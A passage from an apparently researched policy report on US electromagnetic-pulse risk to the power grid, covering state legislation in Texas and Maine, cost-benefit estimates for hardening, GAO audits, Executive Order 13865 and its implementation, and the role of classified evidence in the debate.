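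Hall succeeded in 2025 with SB 75, which created the Texas Grid Security Commission. Texas Scorecard's *House Lawmakers Pass Measure Creating the Texas Grid Security Commission* reported that the Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House passed it 144 to 0. The governor signed it that June. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists EMP and solar storms, along with cyberattacks and malware, as "existential threats" to the grid. The commission includes power companies as well as state agencies. Grassroots Priorities' *SB75* puts the commission's official cost at about $1.65 million over five years, less than the price of protecting Maine's transformers.

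Besides writing a report, the commission is to develop standards for resilience and simulate an attack every two years, according to *The Promise of Senate Bill 75* by Bailey, a graduate fellow at the University of Texas. Bailey called the law a first step that would not completely address the risks. A separate proposal that year, described in LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB1740* (2025), would have paid for equipment directly, through state grants to companies that protected critical parts of the grid. The legislature does not meet in regular session again until January 2027, so Texas cannot turn the commission's advice into law before then without a special session.

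### Did lawmakers see through the claims, or did utilities block them?

Boland blames the utilities. She wrote that their lobbyists were in the State House every day. She also wrote that the committee's chairmen allowed visiting experts three minutes each in 2015 and never took up the two studies. Only three members of the 2013 committee were still on it. She said Woodsome had supported the bill until the end and probably gave in to party pressure.

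Boland sponsored the first bill and was hardly neutral, but the official records support part of her account. The utilities asked for delay, and the largest one led the study. They may have had more to fear from the rule that barred them from charging customers for a failure than from a $3 million order for equipment, because the rule could have cost shareholders a great deal after a bad storm. But the compromise no longer included that rule by the time the Senate voted, so it does not explain the final defeat.

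Central Maine Power quoted a lower price for blocking devices than Resilient Societies did, though Resilient Societies wanted the state to buy them. This suggests that the utility was not inflating the price to defeat the idea.

There is less evidence that legislators recognized exaggerated claims. In the Maine Senate debate, nobody argued that the danger was invented or inflated. The bill's supporters had set the nuclear threat aside, which suggests they thought the bill would do better without it. In Congress, the House passed the GRID Act by voice vote, so there is no record of how many members had doubts.

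The question of who should pay explains more than either reading. New England's cost-sharing rules penalised whichever state acted first, and Woodsome objected on those grounds. A study lets a legislator respond to a frightening warning without raising anyone's bill or judging the engineering. In 2013 a study was also a sensible choice, because Maine had no estimate of its own risks or costs. By 2015 it had two estimates, which agreed about the transformers.

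Cost-sharing rules are not the whole explanation, since Texas legislators were largely free of them and still chose a commission over an order to install equipment. Utilities have influence in Texas too, and now have seats on the commission. But if utilities did block cheap protection in Maine, it was protection against slow currents, and Miramant's $2.3 million would not have protected relays from E1.

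### What would $2 billion buy?

Physics Today noted that Woolsey and Pry cited the EMP Commission's figure of $2 billion for protecting the national grid and compared it with a year of American aid to Pakistan.

The Commission did not propose protecting the whole grid, so a figure of $2 billion can only be the price of protecting part of it. In a passage that the Maine Public Utilities Commission quoted, the Commission wrote that protecting the entire system, or even all of its most valuable components, was "not practical" and that the cost and time would be prohibitive. It wanted to protect only enough equipment to maintain or quickly restore power to the most important users.

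Woolsey may have reached his figure of $40 million for a typical state by dividing the national figure of $2 billion by the number of states, in which case it is not independent support for the national figure.

Maine has about one 240th of the country's population, so multiplying its cost estimates by 240 gives a rough check on the $2 billion figure. Michlig's $3.6 million for blocking devices becomes about $860 million, the $25 million for control rooms becomes $6 billion, and the utility's full list becomes $11 billion. These figures exclude power stations, and Maine's grid may not be typical. Still, they suggest that $2 billion could protect large transformers across the country from slow currents, but probably not control rooms and substations from E1 as well.

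### When would protection pay for itself?

If $2 billion of equipment lasted 30 years, it would cost about $67 million a year. If it would entirely prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it would pay for itself as long as the yearly chance of that loss was greater than $67 million divided by $1 trillion, or about 1 in 15,000. That threshold is low enough that a sceptic who thinks an attack very unlikely might still support the purchase.

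The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. In the table, each row changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Yearly chance at which protection breaks even |
|---|---|
| $2 billion prevents the whole $1 trillion loss | 1 in 15,000 |
| The money carries 5% interest | 1 in 7,700 |
| The equipment prevents a tenth of the loss | 1 in 1,500 |
| The loss is $100 billion | 1 in 1,500 |
| The loss is $2.6 trillion | 1 in 39,000 |
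| Protection costs $11 billion | 1 in 2,700 |
| Protection costs $200 billion | 1 in 150 |
| Protection costs $11 billion and prevents half of a $100 billion loss | 1 in 140 |

The $2.6 trillion figure, which a *Wall Street Journal* article used in 2016, is the top of a Lloyd's estimate for a severe solar storm. The $200 billion figure is the upper end of the range that Militarist Monitor attributed to the Commission, and it covered more than the grid. The last row combines three moderately pessimistic assumptions, which together raise the break-even probability about a hundredfold. An advocate who quotes only the first row is assuming that the cheapest equipment works perfectly.

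Solar storms make the case for some of this equipment much stronger. If a storm with a 1 per cent chance each year would cause a $1 trillion loss, the average loss is $10 billion a year. Blocking devices that cost $67 million a year would pay for themselves by preventing less than 1 per cent of that loss, even if nobody ever used a nuclear weapon. In Maine, counting only Dill's price for replacing the transformers, the manufacturer's offer would have paid for itself if the yearly chance of losing all 15 was above about 1 in 2,000. Equipment that stops only E1 doesn't protect against solar storms, so only the risk of an attack can justify its cost.

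People can use exaggerated arguments to support a sensible measure. A person can support putting a $400,000 device on a $10 million transformer without believing that nine in ten Americans would die. It would be a mistake to reject the device because some of its supporters quoted that death toll.

The exaggeration still does harm when legislators decide how much to spend. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $10 million. At that rate, 265 million deaths would be a loss of more than $2,600 trillion, and a $200 billion programme would break even if the yearly chance of an EMP attack were about 1 in 400,000. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so a legislator who accepted the death toll couldn't tell whether the programme was worth the money.

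## Did federal officials neglect the danger, and what did the 2019 executive order change?

Legislators who declined to act on EMP could assume that federal agencies were dealing with it. The campaigners said those agencies had neglected the danger for years, and that officials then undermined the executive order meant to correct this.

Their best early evidence comes from July 2008, when William Graham presented the EMP Commission's second report to the House Armed Services Committee. The Defense Department had declined the committee's invitation to testify. Graham told the members that the Commission had spent more than a year trying to get an EMP attack included in the government's planning for terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and White House staff worked from 15 standard scenarios, which included a nuclear bomb exploding at ground level in a city. The Commission wanted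 them to add a high-altitude burst, either as another kind of nuclear attack or as a sixteenth scenario, but could not get their cooperation.

The Defense Department's absence is weak evidence of neglect. The department was due to send the Commission its own assessment of the threat later that month and wanted to discuss the subject afterward. Ike Skelton, the committee's chairman, was disappointed but said he understood.

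The dispute over scenarios is more telling, because a plan for a bombed city does not prepare anyone for EMP. Graham explained in 2004 that the rest of the country can send help after an explosion in one city, but a pulse might affect so large an area that too little help could arrive from outside it. DHS did not testify in 2008, so the committee heard only Graham's side. John McHugh admitted he was speculating when he suggested that the department had set the danger aside because it had never happened.

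Graham told the committee that the defence secretary had ordered a series of steps about two years before in response to the Commission's earlier advice, and that the Defense Department was still planning how to carry them out. He said the rest of the government had not begun. Congress was hardly more attentive, and Roscoe Bartlett complained that many of the committee's seats were empty.

### What the auditors found

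In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016), Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed how agencies had responded to the Commission's 2008 report. The report made more than 90 recommendations, most of them to DHS and the Energy Department. GAO compared nine of these, all relevant to the power system, with what the two departments had done by November 2015. It found "some action" on four, meaning that a department had dealt with only part of the recommendation, and no action on the other five.

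One of the nine recommendations was a list of 13 practical measures for the grid. The departments had taken some action on five of them and none on the other eight. The table gives examples from six of the nine recommendations, including this one.

| What the Commission wanted | What DHS and the Energy Department had done by November 2015 |
|---|---|
| Research on how power, water, fuel and other systems depend on each other | 17 reports on electromagnetic threats, but only one about these connections |
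| Protection of control systems | Guidelines that no federal agency had widely adopted |
| A clear statement of who would respond to an attack | A space weather plan that did not cover EMP attacks, and an unfinished plan for long power cuts |
| Spare equipment | One prototype transformer that was easier to transport, in service for two and a half years |
| Exercises to test recovery plans | One exercise about a solar storm and one about sabotage and hacking |
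| Larger emergency power supplies | Nothing |
| Protection for the most valuable power stations and transmission equipment | Nothing |
| Enough trained people for recovery | Nothing |
| Standards for testing and installing protection | Nothing |

GAO was sometimes generous in assessing progress. It counted the 2013 exercise on sabotage and hacking as partial progress, although the scenario did not include an electromagnetic pulse.

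In other ways the table makes the government look less active than it was. Private companies own about 85 per cent of the country's critical electrical infrastructure, so neither department could simply install equipment in it. GAO's comparison also left out anything utilities had done themselves. In February 2018 GAO reported that electricity suppliers had taken some action against electromagnetic risks and that more research was under way.

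The agencies had also paid for much of the evidence that both sides use. In January 2010 Oak Ridge National Laboratory completed six technical reports for DHS, the Energy Department and FERC, the federal energy regulator. The reports included the study of E1 by Savage and colleagues.

GAO's most damaging findings were about organisation. DHS had not decided which of its offices were responsible for electromagnetic risks, and some of its staff did not know what others were doing. Neither DHS nor the Energy Department reported any work to identify the most critical parts of the grid, although national policy required it. FERC had done a similar analysis in 2013 without them. These tasks needed little money and no new physics, and the Commission had asked DHS in 2008 to clarify its responsibilities as soon as possible.

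GAO later marked all its recommendations as implemented, but none of them called for protecting any equipment. GAO had asked the departments to assign responsibilities, identify critical equipment, collect information about the risk, and agree on priorities for research. DHS satisfied the first request by showing GAO the membership and duties of a working group. The Energy Department decided in 2017 that it did not need a new method for identifying critical equipment, then produced one in 2019 because the executive order required it. GAO closed that recommendation only after DHS confirmed in July 2020 that it had received a list.

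DHS was also slow to write a strategy. The defence act for fiscal 2017 gave it six months, until June 2017, but the strategy did not appear until October 2018. DHS, which opened in 2003, wrote in its *Strategy for Protecting and Preparing the Homeland Against Threats of Electromagnetic Pulse* that it had been analysing the problem since it was founded, yet called the document its "first articulation" of a long-term approach.

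### Missiles and solar storms

The charge of neglect fits the armed forces much less well. Graham testified in 2008 that Cold War engineers had designed American nuclear missiles, their bases and the communications that control them to keep working in fields of about 50 kV/m, with a safety margin added. He had no data on how much more they could take, so he could not promise that they would survive the 200 kV/m that Russian generals had described. He also warned that the government was losing its experts. The Energy Department had a large programme to maintain nuclear warheads, but there was no comparable programme to study what those warheads would do to modern equipment.

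Civilian regulators acted mainly on solar storms. In May 2013 FERC ordered NERC, the industry's standards body, to produce rules in two stages. The first stage required grid operators to have procedures for a storm. The second required utilities to periodically assess how their systems would cope with a benchmark storm and to correct serious weaknesses. FERC approved the second-stage standard in September 2016.

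These rules are binding, so the government did not leave the grid's electromagnetic risks entirely to the utilities. They also give some protection against E3, but none against E1.

The campaigners thought NERC's benchmark was far too weak. Peter Vincent Pry complained that it was 8 volts per kilometre, less than a tenth of the 85 that the Commission recommended. But the Commission's figure is its peak field for a nuclear E3 pulse, while NERC's is for a once-in-a-century solar storm. NERC also adjusts the 8 volts for latitude and local geology, which gave Maine a benchmark of 4.53. A fairer comparison is with the 20 volts per kilometre that Pry and Radasky had themselves suggested for a great solar storm. NERC's benchmark still looks low beside that figure, but only by a factor of two or three.

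By early 2019 the federal government had protected its nuclear forces, issued rules on solar storms and paid for a good deal of research. But it had not required anyone to protect the civilian grid against E1, and it had been slow to decide who was in charge. The campaigners were right about that gap. Congress shared the blame because it had never given FERC the power to order such protection directly.

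### What the order told agencies to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 13865, "Coordinating National Resilience to Electromagnetic Pulses", on 26 March 2019. Graham, James Woolsey and Pry, who had pressed for federal action for years, wrote in The National Interest that Trump deserved the gratitude of every American for heeding the Commission. Their article does not establish how much they influenced the order. DHS had already adopted similar goals in its 2018 strategy, so officials may also have shaped it.

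The text published by the White House treats a solar storm as a natural kind of EMP, which means that many of the duties cover both the sun and nuclear weapons. The national security adviser was to coordinate the work and report to the president every year. Seven departments and offices received continuing duties:

- The State Department was to work with allies and strengthen efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.
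- The Defense Department was to improve its ability to detect a pulse and identify who had caused it, share its technical data, and include EMP attacks in its planning scenarios.
- The Interior Department was to survey how well the ground conducts electricity across the 48 adjoining states, which affects the currents in power lines, by March 2023.
- The Commerce Department was to forecast solar storms and help develop standards for commercial protective technology.
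- The Energy Department was to study how pulses enter the grid and what they damage, and to develop pilot projects.
- DHS was to distribute information, assess the risk every four years, coordinate the response to a pulse, and include EMP in its own scenarios and exercises.
- The Director of National Intelligence was to coordinate assessments of which adversaries could carry out an EMP attack and how likely one was.

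The duty to include EMP in DHS's scenarios gave the campaigners what the Commission had failed to obtain before 2008.

The order also set deadlines, many of which depended on earlier tasks. DHS had 90 days to list the country's critical functions and the infrastructure that supports them. It then had a year to work out which of that infrastructure was most vulnerable, 180 days to review the test data and find the gaps, and another 180 days to plan how to fill them. If DHS used all the time allowed, it would finish that last plan in June 2021.

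The order also set a second, parallel series of deadlines. By March 2020 the Energy Department had to publish benchmarks describing a pulse, and DHS had to report on the available protective technology. DHS then had 180 days to start a pilot test of protection for the most vulnerable infrastructure, and another 90 days to write a plan for protecting the rest. The protection plan was therefore due in December 2020, six months before the plan for filling gaps in the test data. The order required DHS to update the protection plan as results came in, but the first version would have had to rely on incomplete evidence.

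A DHS official called the timing requirements "troublesome", according to RTO Insider's *EMP Task Force Takes 'First Bite of the Elephant'*. The complaint is understandable because the two sequences overlapped. Campaigners could answer that the Commission had published its advice eleven years earlier, so DHS should not have been starting from the beginning.

### What it did not require or fund

Executive Order 13865 called for encouraging private companies and offering them incentives, but it did not require any utility to buy or install equipment. It gave DHS a year to identify rules and other measures that might persuade companies to act, including ways to recover their costs, but did not create any of them.

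The order also provided no money. Agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations" from Congress. Nobody outside the government could use the order to sue an agency that missed a deadline. Both provisions are routine in executive orders and do not suggest that the White House was insincere. But they meant that the order could speed up planning and research much more easily than it could change the equipment in substations.

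### How people reacted

The Heritage Foundation welcomed the order. In *The White House Was Right to Issue the Executive Order*, Brookes (2019) called it an important first step and contrasted it with an order by President Obama that had dealt only with space weather. Brookes conceded that an EMP attack was unlikely, which other campaigners seldom did, and acknowledged that some people questioned the need for the order. He wanted Congress to hold hearings and press for a public version of the national security adviser's annual report. He also wanted the White House to put DHS in charge of EMP policy, because responsibility was spread over so many departments.

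A month later the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, argued in its talking points on EPRI's study that defending against a nuclear attack was a job for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Utilities had also told GAO that protective devices might be expensive and make the grid less reliable. The order left equipment decisions to the companies, so they had little in it to oppose.

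NERC had its own EMP task force, whose early work RTO Insider described as a "first bite of the elephant". That work did not quickly lead to a binding standard, and in September 2020 Pry was still complaining that utilities were not required to protect themselves against nuclear EMP.

Graham, Woolsey and Pry soon published an article attacking the officials responsible for carrying out the order. They wrote that a "cabal" of about five career officials at DHS and the Energy Department had obstructed preparations under Obama and could now do so again. They claimed that these officials were promoting EPRI's research so that the agencies could comply with the order by doing little or nothing. The article did not name the officials or cite any decision of theirs. It also misdescribed EPRI's findings as "merely localized effects", although EPRI had warned of blackouts across several states.

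Some of what the campaigners called obstruction was a disagreement about the danger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads DHS's work on EMP, says on its website that an attack by a country with basic nuclear weapons and missiles might disrupt a region but is unlikely to cause catastrophic damage to the grid across the continent. It thinks a country with highly developed nuclear forces might cause widespread harm as part of an escalating war. This is close to what the engineering studies found. An agency with this view may reasonably give EMP a lower priority than the Commission wanted, but it would still have to explain missing its own deadlines.

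### What the agencies delivered

In August 2020 DHS published a short account of its progress, the *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Program Status Report*. The table compares that progress with the order's timetable and uses other records to fill some of the gaps. Where a deadline depended on an earlier task, the table gives the latest date the original timetable allowed.

| Task | Due | What is known of the result |
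|---|---|---|
| List critical functions and the infrastructure behind them | June 2019 | DHS published a preliminary list of functions in April 2019, and the Energy Department listed critical energy components that year |
| Update federal response plans | September 2019 | In 2020 FEMA chose its 2017 plan for long power cuts as the baseline |
| First four-yearly risk assessment | March 2020 | DHS was still refining its models for it in August 2020 |
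| Benchmarks for the pulse | March 2020 | The Energy Department issued them in January 2021 |
| Report on protective technology | March 2020 | DHS completed a first catalogue of equipment and testing firms in June 2020 |
| Identify the most vulnerable infrastructure | June 2020 | By August 2020 DHS could select a limited set of systems for assessment |
| Pilot test of civilian protection | September 2020 | DHS was taking part in a project in San Antonio |
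| Review test data and find gaps | December 2020 | Researchers still lacked important data in 2022 |

DHS admitted that its models for deciding what mattered most had taken longer than expected. A pulse could break the same component in thousands of places at once, leaving too few spare parts and repair crews, and the department's usual methods did not cover that. This is a real difficulty, and EPRI's critics had raised the same point about relays. DHS also wrote that it would test vulnerable components and protective devices "as funding becomes available". The order had provided no money for this testing, which was the work most likely to settle the argument over the grid.

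Michael Mabee, who campaigns for grid security, called the report a national disgrace. In *EMP Progress Report* (Mabee, 2020), he argued that it was late and mostly described work that had begun before the order. The second criticism has some support, since DHS cited protection guidelines from 2016 and FEMA's plan from 2017, and Mabee found that the department's web page on critical functions had gone up three weeks before Trump signed the order. But in calling the report late, he seems to have confused it with the annual report that the order required the national security adviser to submit to the president. The order did not require DHS to publish a progress report of this kind.

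Mabee and Pry also disputed the government's role in pilot projects. The San Antonio Electromagnetic Defense Initiative aimed to show how a whole region could withstand a pulse. Mabee wrote that DHS had joined it late and was taking credit for other people's work, though he praised the DHS employees who were helping. Pry went further, writing that the government had started no pilot projects to protect the grid, had given no material support to independent ones, and had ignored an offer from Duke Energy, a large utility, to provide an extra-high-voltage transformer for testing. If so, officials passed up a chance to answer one of the main objections to EPRI's study, which had relied on models of such transformers.

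The campaigners rarely mentioned other work that was under way. In March 2020 DHS, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began checking whether key safety features of nuclear power plants would keep working after a pulse, and expected to finish in late 2021. FEMA had built hardened facilities at some private radio stations so that the president could still speak to the public. A working group on backup power met monthly and had more than 80 members from companies and all levels of government.

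Meanwhile, Congress had put much of the order's programme into law. Section 1740 of the defence act for fiscal 2020 replaced several of the order's deadlines with fixed dates. The order allowed 180 days for the civilian pilot test, counted from the completion of both the benchmarks and the technology report, so the Energy Department's delay moved that deadline to July 2021 at the earliest. The act required DHS to develop and begin the test by 22 September 2020, whether or not the benchmarks were ready.

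For response plans, the act gave FEMA nine months longer than the order had. The act also required a national exercise by December 2020. FEMA was planning to hold it in fiscal 2021, which began on 1 October 2020, so it would meet the deadline only by holding the exercise in the first twelve weeks of that fiscal year.

### Under Biden

President Biden left the order in place, and agencies continued to carry it out. DHS released a report on protecting the national public warning system from EMP, with recommendations for federal, state and local agencies and private companies.

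The Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (December 2022) found that agencies were still carrying out Congress's earlier instructions. Industry, researchers and policymakers broadly agreed that a high-altitude pulse might endanger the grid, but disagreed about how great the risk was and whether extensive hardening was necessary or even feasible. Missing data still made it hard to produce an authoritative risk assessment, and the service suggested that military and civilian researchers share more of what they knew.

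Funding remained uncertain. The 2021 infrastructure law allowed agencies to spend some of its money on EMP research but did not guarantee that they would. Federal planners were also assessing a grid that was changing as solar panels, wind turbines and batteries were added, and research on how the electronics in this equipment would respond to a pulse had barely begun.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what the agencies had completed. In October 2023 the Secure the Grid Coalition asked DHS for every document connected with the reports and briefings that Congress had required in 2016 and 2019 (Waller 2023, *Request under the Freedom of Information Act*). The request shows that the campaigners did not have all of these documents, but not that DHS had failed to write them, since the law required many of them to go to congressional committees rather than to the public.

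### Trump's second term

On 18 March 2025 Trump signed *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, an order that shifted more responsibility for disasters to states, local governments and individuals. It directed the national security adviser to review federal policies on infrastructure, continuity of government and disaster response, and named 13 of them. Order 13865, the EMP order, was not on the list, but officials could still have examined it because the review was supposed to cover "all critical infrastructure policies".

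Another part of the 2025 order could affect EMP work more directly. It called the government's lists of essential and critical functions bureaucratic and overbroad, and gave DHS a year to propose changes. The lists include the National Critical Functions, which DHS had used as the starting point for its work under Order 13865.

The 2025 order also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a National Risk Register within 240. The strategy appeared in June 2026, about a year late. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) names space weather as a hazard to infrastructure but does not mention EMP. It calls for the government to base its priorities on realistic assessments of risk "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

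The strategy does not specify which scenarios that phrase refers to, though a critic of the EMP campaign might read it as a rejection of *One Second After*. The omission of EMP does not reveal what the White House thought about it, because the strategy is a short statement of principles that does not mention hurricanes or earthquakes either, and nobody thinks the White House considers those fantastical. Its promise that no adversary should be able to hold the country at risk could easily include a nuclear-armed one.

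The National Risk Register may matter more for EMP than the wording of the strategy. It is supposed to quantify natural and hostile threats to infrastructure, and officials are supposed to use those figures to set budgets. Because there have been no EMP attacks, officials would have to guess how likely one is. A very low estimate could leave EMP without funding, while a higher one, combined with the death toll the campaign predicts, could make it one of the top priorities. The Register was due in November 2025. The strategy still described it as a future project in June 2026, and the White House had apparently not published one by December.

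That August, Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the bulk power system. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, explains that the order allows the energy secretary to prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose a risk to national security. The secretary could use this power to keep suspect foreign equipment out of the grid, but not to make utilities protect their relays from a pulse.

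Order 13865 appears to have remained in force in December 2026. CISA was still citing it as a basis for its work in November 2025, and neither the 2025 order nor the 2026 strategy revoked it. CISA says the 2020 defence act codified the order's principles, which is largely correct. The act preserved the executive branch's authority to carry out the order and made many of its tasks legal duties. It did not include the annual report to the president, the survey of the ground or the search for ways to help utilities recover their costs, so a president could end those by revoking the order. The risk assessments required every four years would continue, because they were still in the U.S. Code in March 2026 and only Congress can remove them. The next briefing to Congress on those assessments is due by March 2028.

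## How did secrecy affect the argument?

Much of the best evidence about EMP is secret. Utilities and critics could not check many of the claims that campaigners and officials made, and federal agencies did not always know each other's findings.

### What was secret, and from whom

The EMP Commission worked with classified material from the start. *Chairman's Report* (Graham, 2017) identifies only two of the Commission's reports from 2001 to 2008 as unclassified, both on civilian infrastructure. Its other reports from those years dealt with military systems. *Incompetency on EMP endangers America* (Pry, 2018) counts 14 more reports after the Commission was revived, ten of them unclassified.

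The Defense Department knew the most about the pulse itself, but its threat standard for military equipment, numbered 2169C in 2020, is not public. High Frontier's *EMP Commission Reports Continue to Dribble Out* (2018) quotes the Commission's complaint that the department would not give companies specific information about the pulse. The department had not shared much with other agencies either, and DHS was turning to the Energy Department for advice on protecting the grid.

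Test results were hard to get too. In the January 2021 memorandum that recommended a pulse for civilian use, Brouillette said the Energy Department, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and other bodies had archives of tests on electrical equipment, which they could make available "as appropriate". He wanted the results of new assessments safeguarded and shared with government agencies. Some secrecy was commercial, as when EPRI did not name the relays it had tested.

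The grid's weak points were another sensitive subject. Graham wrote that modelling by FERC "reportedly" showed that losing nine large substations would cause a long national blackout. His Commission's charter gave it access to all relevant classified data, as Pry told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2017. Graham may have written "reportedly" because he could not confirm in public what he had read, but a reader cannot tell whether he had seen the model or only a news story about it.

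### Eighteen months to publication

The revived Commission dated its final reports July 2017, and Pry expected the Defense Department to finish its security review in time for publication that December. On 28 December, with nothing published, Graham and Pry called on President Trump in a Washington Times article to order the department to publish the reports as unclassified. They also wanted him to fire several groups of officials, including some in a Pentagon office that they accused of sabotaging the Commission.

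The first three reports, including the executive report and the Commission's estimate of E3, came out on 8 May 2018 (Mabee, 2018, *Three New EMP Commission Reports Released*). High Frontier's *Key EMP Commission Reports!* (2018) explains that Graham had set up his own website to publish the reports because the government was slow to post them even after clearing them. Three more followed in June. *More New EMP Commission Reports Released* (Mabee, 2018) says they had been gathering dust for 11 months.

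The department dated its clearance of the last four reports to July 2018, but three of them did not appear until 21 January 2019. Secure the Grid's *Final Three Unclassified EMP Commission Reports Released* (2019) called the July date "disingenuous" and said the Commission had been fighting for publication since 2017.

The dates support the complaint about delay. A security review might reasonably take months, but it does not explain why three reports stayed unpublished for half a year after the department had cleared them. The dates are weaker evidence of sabotage, since all ten reports came out and High Frontier itself mostly blamed lethargy.

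The reviewers also cut passages from Graham's report, replacing them with the words "deleted text" many times. The surrounding sentences suggest that at least two of the cuts concerned North Korean satellites. Readers cannot tell whether the missing material was strong evidence or only speculation. Clearance also does not mean that anyone has checked the facts. The cleared report dates the launch of one of the North Korean satellites to 2016 in one place and to February 2017 in another.

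### A public pulse for civilian engineers

The Commission reported that utilities and manufacturers needed a public specification of the E3 pulse to design protection against it and to justify passing the cost on to customers. It published its own estimate in May 2018. The government first issued reference waveforms for civilian infrastructure on 11 January 2021, in Brouillette's memorandum.

For E1, Brouillette adopted a curve that the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, had published in 1996. Secrecy therefore does not explain why civilian agencies waited until 2021 to recommend the curve. Secrecy mattered more for E3, where the disputed peak values differed by a factor of more than three.

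The memorandum also shows that officials can publish useful figures without disclosing everything. Brouillette set the benchmarks at twice the levels that the Department of Energy then thought likely, to allow for errors in the models and future changes in the threat. An engineer can test equipment against those benchmarks without seeing the military standard. Two years later, the department published its *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023). EPRI prepared the guide, although Graham and Pry had accused it of "junk science".

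### The generals and the super-EMP weapon

Outsiders could check little of the evidence. At the July 2008 hearing before the House Armed Services Committee, for example, Graham said that the Commission had brought two senior Russian generals to the United States and questioned them for a day. The generals lectured at the general staff academy and had written about advanced weapons. According to Graham, they said that Russia had developed a "super-EMP" weapon that could produce fields in the range of 200 kV/m, and that Russian and other engineers were earning Western wages helping North Korea design its nuclear weapons.

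The transcript confirms that Graham gave this account, but it does not name the generals, and Graham offered no notes of the meeting. He said he was not too surprised by the figure because it had already appeared in open Russian writing as an upper limit. But the generals had written about such weapons themselves, so the meeting and the published articles may not be independent sources.

Some of the Russian writing is available. Pry quotes a 1991 article by General Vladimir Belous that mentions "several hundred kilovolts per meter". But Belous was describing an alleged American project, and his example used a 10-megaton explosion, a thousand times larger than the 10 kilotons Graham told the committee would be enough. Pry argues that Russian military writers often disguise their own programmes as foreign ones. That may be true, but it would make an article about an American weapon count as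 evidence of a Russian one, just as an article about a Russian weapon would.

*Nuclear EMP Attack Scenarios and Combined-Arms Cyber Warfare* (Pry, 2017) quotes a more direct statement by a Russian newspaper writer, who said in 2006 that Russia's nuclear forces relied on super-EMP. It also quotes a 2014 article from a Chinese air force university that puts the field from nuclear EMP at 10 to 100 kV/m, at most half the generals' figure. None of these writers gives a measurement.

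The part of the story about North Korea changed over the years.

| Who told it, and when | Field | What the Russians were said to have told the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, 2008 | About 200 kV/m | Russian and other engineers were helping North Korea design nuclear weapons |
| Radasky and Pry, 2010 | Not given | A brain drain had enabled North Korea to build a super-EMP weapon |
| Pry, 2014 | Not given | Scientists had gone to North Korea, which could develop the weapon within a few years |
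| Graham, June 2017 | 200 kV/m | The warhead's design had "accidentally" reached North Korea |
| Pry, October 2017 | Over 100 kV/m | The same, and Chinese and Pakistani scientists were there too |

Pry gave the 2014 version in an interview with VOA (2014), the US government's international broadcaster, recalling that the generals opened with the words "we have bad news". Graham gave the first 2017 version on 38 North, a website about North Korea, and Pry (2017) submitted the second to Congress.

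Engineers helping with a bomb programme is worrying, but it is not the same as the transfer of a particular warhead design. Graham may have known about the transfer in 2008 and kept quiet because the information was still sensitive, or the story may have become stronger as it was repeated. The stronger version is now in circulation, and only someone who can read the Commission's record of the meeting can tell which explanation is right.

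By October 2017 Pry was telling Congress that North Korea "probably" had an enhanced-EMP weapon. He pointed to a North Korean technical report, published two days after that September's nuclear test, which he said accurately described how such a weapon works. An accurate description would not show that North Korea had built one. Graham recommended in his report that the United States build its own enhanced-EMP weapons, which he said would not require nuclear testing. If he is right, the lack of a recognisable North Korean test is little evidence either way about whether the country has the weapon.

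Outsiders can still partly check the 200 kV/m figure, because the theory of E1 is public and physicists can calculate how strong a field a special design could produce. The older reference curves in Brouillette's memorandum peak at 50 to 65 kV/m, but they do not rule out a stronger pulse from a special weapon. Calculations cannot show whether Russia built such a weapon or whether North Korea obtained the design.

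### How secrecy helped both sides

Campaigners could appeal to evidence that their opponents were not allowed to discuss. In their December 2017 article, Graham and Pry wrote that EPRI's two experts either had no access to classified information or had ignored classified data that contradicted them. They did not say what the data were, which made the claim impossible for EPRI to answer or for readers to judge.

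The Air Force's Electromagnetic Defense Task Force made a better criticism in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). It wrote that EPRI had access to the Defense Department's threat scenarios but chose milder ones from the Energy Department. It also pointed out that the most damaging burst heights were available in open literature, where anyone could check them. Mabee (2019) soon repeated this second point in *EDTF Discredits False EPRI EMP Report*.

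Officials could play down a warning without giving reasons. In 2014 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which advises the government on foreign nuclear weapons, completed a classified report on EMP that the public could not read. The Commission thought the intelligence agencies had grossly understated the threat, and Graham wrote that the report had held up action on the Commission's advice.

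Graham's answer was just as hard to assess. He called the intelligence report "factually erroneous and analytically unsound" and asked the Director of National Intelligence to withdraw it, but did not describe any errors. The Commission had written a critique and wanted it sent to everyone who had received the report. The public therefore knew that two groups with access to secrets disagreed, but had no way to tell which was right.

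Few people had both the clearance and the knowledge to take part, and they often worked together. Pry told Congress in 2017 that the existing commissioners were the nation's foremost experts and had worked on the subject for 17 years. He wrote three of the ten unclassified reports himself and drafted most of a section of Graham's report. William Radasky co-wrote two more.

In such a small group, people can end up citing their own claims as someone else's opinion. Graham's report quotes Henry Cooper of High Frontier as warning that up to 90 per cent of Americans could die. Cooper's source was the Commission's testimony, and Graham's footnote leads to the 2008 hearing, where Graham himself had endorsed the figure.

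Either side could use missing data to support its case. In his paper on foreign views, Pry admits that there is little direct evidence of how North Korea and Iran would use nuclear weapons, because their programmes are secret. But he finds "compelling circumstantial evidence" that they have plans for an EMP attack or will make them. This evidence includes the 1998 testimony of Hwang Chang-yop, a senior North Korean defector, that the North would "devastate" Japan in a war. Pry concedes that Hwang did not mention EMP, but thinks it may be significant that North Korea expected to do this with only one or two bombs.

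Others treated the lack of data as a reason to wait. According to Pry, a senior DHS official said in autumn 2017 that the EMP threat was theoretical and needed much longer study. More study was a reasonable request, but some of the data DHS lacked were in other departments' archives.

### The case for secrecy

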